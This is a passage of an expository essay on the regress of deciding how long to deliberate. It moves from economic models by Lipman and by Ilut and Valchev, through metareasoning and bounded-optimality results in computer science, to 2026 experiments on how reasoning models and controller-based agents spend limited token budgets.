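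So he proposes judging each level separately. An action is rational if its expected utility is at least as high as that of any other action, and a way of deliberating is rational if it does at least as well as any other way, counting the time and effort deliberation takes. This also removes the need for a limit problem. People face several decision problems, perhaps only those at the first few levels, and each can have its own solution. At the twelfth level, it may be rational not to deliberate at all.

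But Thorstad seems to treat Lipman's way of modelling choice as a norm. Lipman doesn't claim that the chosen option is rational in Thorstad's sense. He could say that "10 cents" looked best to the person who gave that answer and still call the answer wrong. The objection works against anyone who uses the fixed point as a standard for how people ought to decide. Lipman partly invites the normative reading, since he uses words like "optimal" and asks whether an agent can be "completely rational" given its perceptions.

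Judging the levels separately also leaves Lipman's own question unanswered. In the bet on the prime number, taking the $100 may be the best action while calling the shop is the best way to deliberate. An economist who wants to predict what the agent does next needs to compare these two options, and Lipman puts them on one list so that the agent can compare them. The philosopher Hanti Lin proposed in 2014 that an agent may stop at a finite level, once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than one of the available acts.

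### Where later models stop

Lipman (1999) later found a shorter way to avoid the regress, in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. If the agent prefers the $100, it must think the digit might be 1, so the modeller adds an impossible state in which it is 1.

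The theory starts from what the agent prefers after receiving each piece of information and doing whatever thinking it is going to do. The modeller then works backwards to states and probabilities that would represent those preferences. Lipman calls the regress "moot" here. It makes no sense to ask how the agent could carry out such a complicated optimisation, because it is only the modeller's description of what the agent managed to do. Since the theory starts after deliberation has ended, the regress doesn't arise in it, but it also can't be used to work out how long the agent should think.

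Lipman's conditions also exclude some agents that a theory of limited rationality ought to cover. They require that if A tells the agent at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A tells it at least as much as C. An agent with time for only one step of deduction can violate this requirement. It can work out B from A, and C from B, but if it learns only A, it runs out of time before reaching C. Lipman himself points out that the requirement rules out agents with a fixed amount of time to think.

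The economists Ilut and Valchev, in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, put the deliberation back in. In their main application, a household knows exactly how much money it has but not how much of it to spend. It starts with a guess based on its memory of similar situations, and it can think harder to get a better but still imperfect idea of the best amount. Let V be the variance of its uncertainty about that amount before thinking, and W the variance afterwards. The household chooses W, which can't be larger than V, to make

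W + κ ln(V/W)

as small as possible. The first term is the expected squared error and the second is the deliberation cost, where κ (kappa) measures how costly thinking is. The minimum is at W = κ. So if κ is 4 and the household starts with a variance of 9, it thinks until the variance has fallen to 4. If it starts at 3, it doesn't think at all and acts on its first guess.

A household can therefore be confident and wrong for a long time. If it believes it should spend a lot, it stays poor, and because it keeps meeting the same situation, it has no reason to think again. Ilut and Valchev use this to explain why many households have almost no wealth year after year.

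In this model the regress stops at F(P). The household chooses how hard to think, and it makes that choice perfectly and without effort. Ilut and Valchev note that it would be a paradox if people needed effortful reasoning to find out whether effortful reasoning was needed. They avoid this by having the household's confidence in its first guess automatically determine whether it reasons further. The household also has no doubts about κ or about its own confidence, so it has nothing to investigate one level up. Lipman had considered assuming that an agent is uncertain at only finitely many levels, and rejected this as far too strong. Ilut and Valchev assume a strong version of it, which gives them a formula for when people stop thinking. Lipman's fixed point does not provide one.

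## How do artificial agents decide how long to think?

A machine can't work through an endless series of decisions about thinking. At some point it has to carry out an instruction without first deliberating about it, so the designer has to choose where the deliberating stops. In computer science, metareasoning means reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.

### The value of a computation

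In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald introduced the usual measure in metareasoning, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) explains it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from running a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and act once no computation has a positive value. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defines a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, and discusses its use in a high-stakes area of medicine.

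In the bet on the prime number, testing the number raises the expected payoff from $100 to $140, so the value of the test is 40 minus its cost. That is 30 if the test costs $10 and −50 if it costs $90. With equal chances of each, the value is −10, and the agent shouldn't run the test straight away. But the $5 manual has a positive value, because the agent can go on to run the test if it turns out to be cheap:

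0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 10.

The agent has to look two steps ahead to find this. A common shortcut, called the myopic rule, is to value each computation as if it were the last. An agent that reads the manual and then acts at once still gets $100, so the rule gives the manual a value of −5 and the agent doesn't buy it. Callaway and colleagues describe the same problem for an emergency manager who can run simulations of an approaching tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more might be, so a manager who values them one at a time may stop too early. The myopic rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

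The designer can plan further ahead by modeling the agent's thinking as a metalevel decision process. The states are the agent's possible beliefs, and the actions are the computations and stopping. Each computation carries a penalty and changes the beliefs with known probabilities. Stopping yields the expected utility of whichever outside action looks best given the current beliefs.

In the bet, the best plan is still to buy the manual and run the test only if it is cheap. This plan is also a decision procedure on Lipman's list D₂. The designer ends the list there by treating the price of the manual as known.

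Someone still has to solve the metalevel process, and solving it exactly usually takes too long, so Callaway and colleagues find an approximate solution before the agent needs it. The benefit of computing normally lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate: the benefit if the next computation were the last, and the benefit of perfect information ($40 in the bet). Their program learns how much weight to give each by trying different weights on simulated problems.

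The learned rule was tested on an agent that could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would happen. The rule scored at most 5.19% below the best possible score at every deliberation cost tested, and on average 20.3% above the myopic rule. The agent faces Conlisk's F(P) because it weighs the cost of more evidence, but it doesn't evaluate whether the rule itself is worth using.

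### Where the regress returns

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, object that subtracting the cost of thinking doesn't make the agent's problem any simpler. Suppose that finding the option with the highest utility U is too expensive. The agent might instead look for the option with the highest

U − C,

where C is the cost of evaluating it. But maximising this difference is the same kind of problem as before, with a cost of its own, so the agent is back in Conlisk's sequence. The new problem is also typically harder than the old one. Ortega and colleagues don't object to agents using metareasoning, but they deny that it can serve as the formal solution to bounded rationality.

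Their own solution is for the agent to maximise U until it is interrupted at a moment it couldn't foresee, then act on the best option it has found. An observer could describe the agent as if it had balanced U against C, though it never made that calculation. This suits an agent with an unpredictable deadline, but it helps less in the bet on the prime number, where nothing interrupts the agent and it still has to decide whether to buy the manual.

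### How hard is the second level?

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), proved that several simple forms of metareasoning are hard. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all its time on the third. The company therefore can't find the best schedule by adding one hour at a time.

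They proved that the general version of this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose answers can be checked quickly. The problem becomes easy if each further hour saves no more than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they need a long setup before they produce any improvement.

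The other two problems involve uncertainty about what the thinking will reveal. In one, a robot can dig at one site or stay put, and staying put is worth 1. It has a one-in-eight chance of finding gold worth 5 at the first site, an even chance of silver worth 3 at the second, and an even chance of copper worth 2 at the third. It has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units and the others take two each. The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because only gold could be better. Otherwise it should test for copper. Choosing the first test in such problems is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete ones), even if each site allows only one test and has only a few possible values. Choosing tests to work out the state of the world can be harder still.

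*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) contains a result about Markov decision processes that sounds more encouraging. These are planning problems where each action has a penalty and leads to new situations with known probabilities. Lin's agent has a planning program and can either act on its current plan or let the program run longer. The world keeps changing while the program runs, as it would for a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Lin proved that finding the best times to think is at most polynomially harder than running the program to the end and ignoring the penalty for thinking. If the program takes n steps, the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

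This is consistent with the hardness results. Lin's agent has one program that always runs the same steps in the same order, so it only decides whether to think. Conitzer and Sandholm's agents also decide what to think about, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Lin's bound is also relative to the planning program's running time, so if the program takes a year, the bound allows the metareasoning to take much longer than a year.

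The proof's method isn't much use to an agent with limited time either. It runs the planning program to the end, records every step, and then works out when the agent should have stopped. By then the agent has already done all the thinking that stopping early would have avoided. Lin points this out and adds that the agent would also have to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress again. In practice, Lin applies the myopic rule afresh at every step, so the agent can still decide to think more later.

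The hardness proofs show that a designer can't assume that choosing what to think about is easy just because the agent knows what each computation would achieve. But they are about finding exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out good approximations. A rule that needs little computation may do nearly as well on ordinary problems. The proofs also don't show that each further level is harder than the last.

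### Choosing a program instead

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed that designers stop asking for the best action or the best sequence of computations and look for the best program. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a program l is bounded-optimal if it makes

V(l, M, E)

as large as possible among all the programs that M can run. V is the expected utility of what actually happens when M runs l in those environments.

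V already accounts for the time spent thinking at every level. If a chess program spends too long working out how long to think, it loses on time and its score falls. The designer doesn't need to subtract a separate penalty for metareasoning, and the program doesn't need to compute a justification for its stopping rule while it runs. A best program always exists, because the machine can hold only finitely many different programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most of them can't play chess, but at least one has the best expected result under tournament rules.

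Russell and Subramanian found such programs for some very simple machines. Suppose a mail sorter has three rules for reading an address. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. If it runs only the slowest rule, it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so the expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, it has only the first answer with probability 0.5 and both with probability 0.3. That gives

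0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25,

and no other sequence does better. The machine doesn't decide how long to think at all, since the designer has fixed the order in advance.

Lipman's modeller and Russell and Subramanian's designer both stand outside the agent. The modeller only describes how the options look to the agent, while the designer compares programs by their actual results, using a utility function that the programs needn't contain. The agent that mistakes the $5 manual for a swindle is optimal by Lipman's standard, but it isn't bounded-optimal if the same machine could run a program that buys the manual and earns $10 more on average. The designer's list of programs is also finite, so it always has a best member, whereas Lipman's list can keep growing and may not have one.

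The designer's search also takes time. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian give a method whose running time grows with n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. They expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to reach with richer sets of programs, so they suggest an easier target: a program that, on a machine faster by some constant factor, would do as well as any other program does on the original machine. The designer can build one by stringing together good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, without knowing when the next letter is likely to come.

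A designer who accounted for the computation used to search for a program would face the regress in the agent's place. But the designer searches only once, and the program may then make millions of decisions. This advantage disappears if the agent has only one decision to make. In that case, as Russell and Subramanian note, bounded optimality is the same as choosing the best deliberation for that decision.

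### How language models spend a limited budget

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write, which is a word or piece of a word, takes time and money. Several experiments from 2026 measure how well these models use a limited budget. No test score could confirm or refute Lipman's theorem, which is about when a list of options is complete.

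Fan, Cheng and colleagues (*Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, 2026) gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Five were open Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. Each model could see all the questions and their point values, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could answer in any order.

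The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and put less effort into later ones. Averaged over all seven models, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received went from −0.17 with five questions to −0.48 with twenty. Even with twenty questions, the average correlation between effort and points was only 0.11, and the highest for any single model was 0.23. The open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in five-question exams and 40% in twenty-question exams.

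When Fan and colleagues told the open models to plan how to use their budget, this share rose from 40% to 54% on the longest exams, but the models still didn't favour questions worth more points. All seven models scored higher on these exams, by an average of 5 points, under a simple rule that gave each question a separate prompt and an equal share of the budget. Some of this gain may come from seeing one question at a time. On five-question exams, the shared budget was better by 2.6 points on average.

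In Conlisk's notation, these models mostly work on P, the question itself, and do little about F(P), the problem of deciding how to solve P. The equal split is a designer's answer to F(P), so the model doesn't have to think about it. The study didn't include any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may divide their effort better.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to estimate how many tokens a problem will take before starting on it. The model first writes a label that either predicts whether the solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or marks the problem as one to skip. They first trained it on examples labelled with the number of tokens that solutions had used. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward, and rewarded a correct answer only if the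 predicted token range was also right.

They gave the model three-problem tests with the harder problems placed early. With 512 tokens for the whole test, training raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. The predicted token use matched the actual use 87–92% of the time across their settings. Better rationing of tokens can't explain the whole gain, because training also raised the score from 0.55 to 1.08 when the easy problems came first and working in order was a sensible plan. The model had probably also become better at solving the problems or at keeping its answers short.

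The labels helped mainly when the budget was tight. Zhao and colleagues trained another version without them, rewarding only correct answers. On the hard papers, with the 1,024-token budget used in training, this version scored 1.19 and the version with labels scored 1.12. With 512 tokens, the version without labels scored 0.68 and the version with labels scored 0.93.

This model does face F(P), since it decides whether a problem is worth attempting. The label also uses tokens from the budget, but the model always writes one without first deciding whether it is worth the tokens. Training settled that beforehand, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer would.

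Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, assigned metareasoning to a separate controller. Other model calls, the "workers", do the task itself. In each cycle, the controller reviews what the workers have found, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the budget it would use, and writes instructions for the workers. The controller's calls count towards the same budget as the workers' calls. Dahal and colleagues compared this with a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call.

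One of their benchmarks was ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 calls, the agent with the controller passed 71.5% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The controller also helped in all eleven other comparisons at the largest budgets, which covered four sets of tasks and three models.

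With smaller budgets, the controller could lower the agent's score. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the agent with the controller scored 56.6% on ProgramBench, while the simpler agent scored 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the agent with the controller scored higher, at 67.2% to 65.3%.

The agents had the same limit on calls but didn't use the same number. With GPT-5.5, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the agent with the controller used nearly all of them. Some of the controller's advantage may come from not stopping early. But that can't be the whole explanation, because with Opus 4.8 the simpler agent roughly doubled its calls as the limit rose from 400 to 1,200, and its score went up by less than three points. Calls also vary in length, so agents with the same limit can use different amounts of computation.

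The controller faces F(P). It follows a prompt to judge which option is worth the remaining budget, and doesn't calculate the value of a computation. Dahal and colleagues designed it to go through the same four stages in every cycle. An agent that could skip the stages when calls are scarce would have to decide whether the controller was worth using, which is F²(P).
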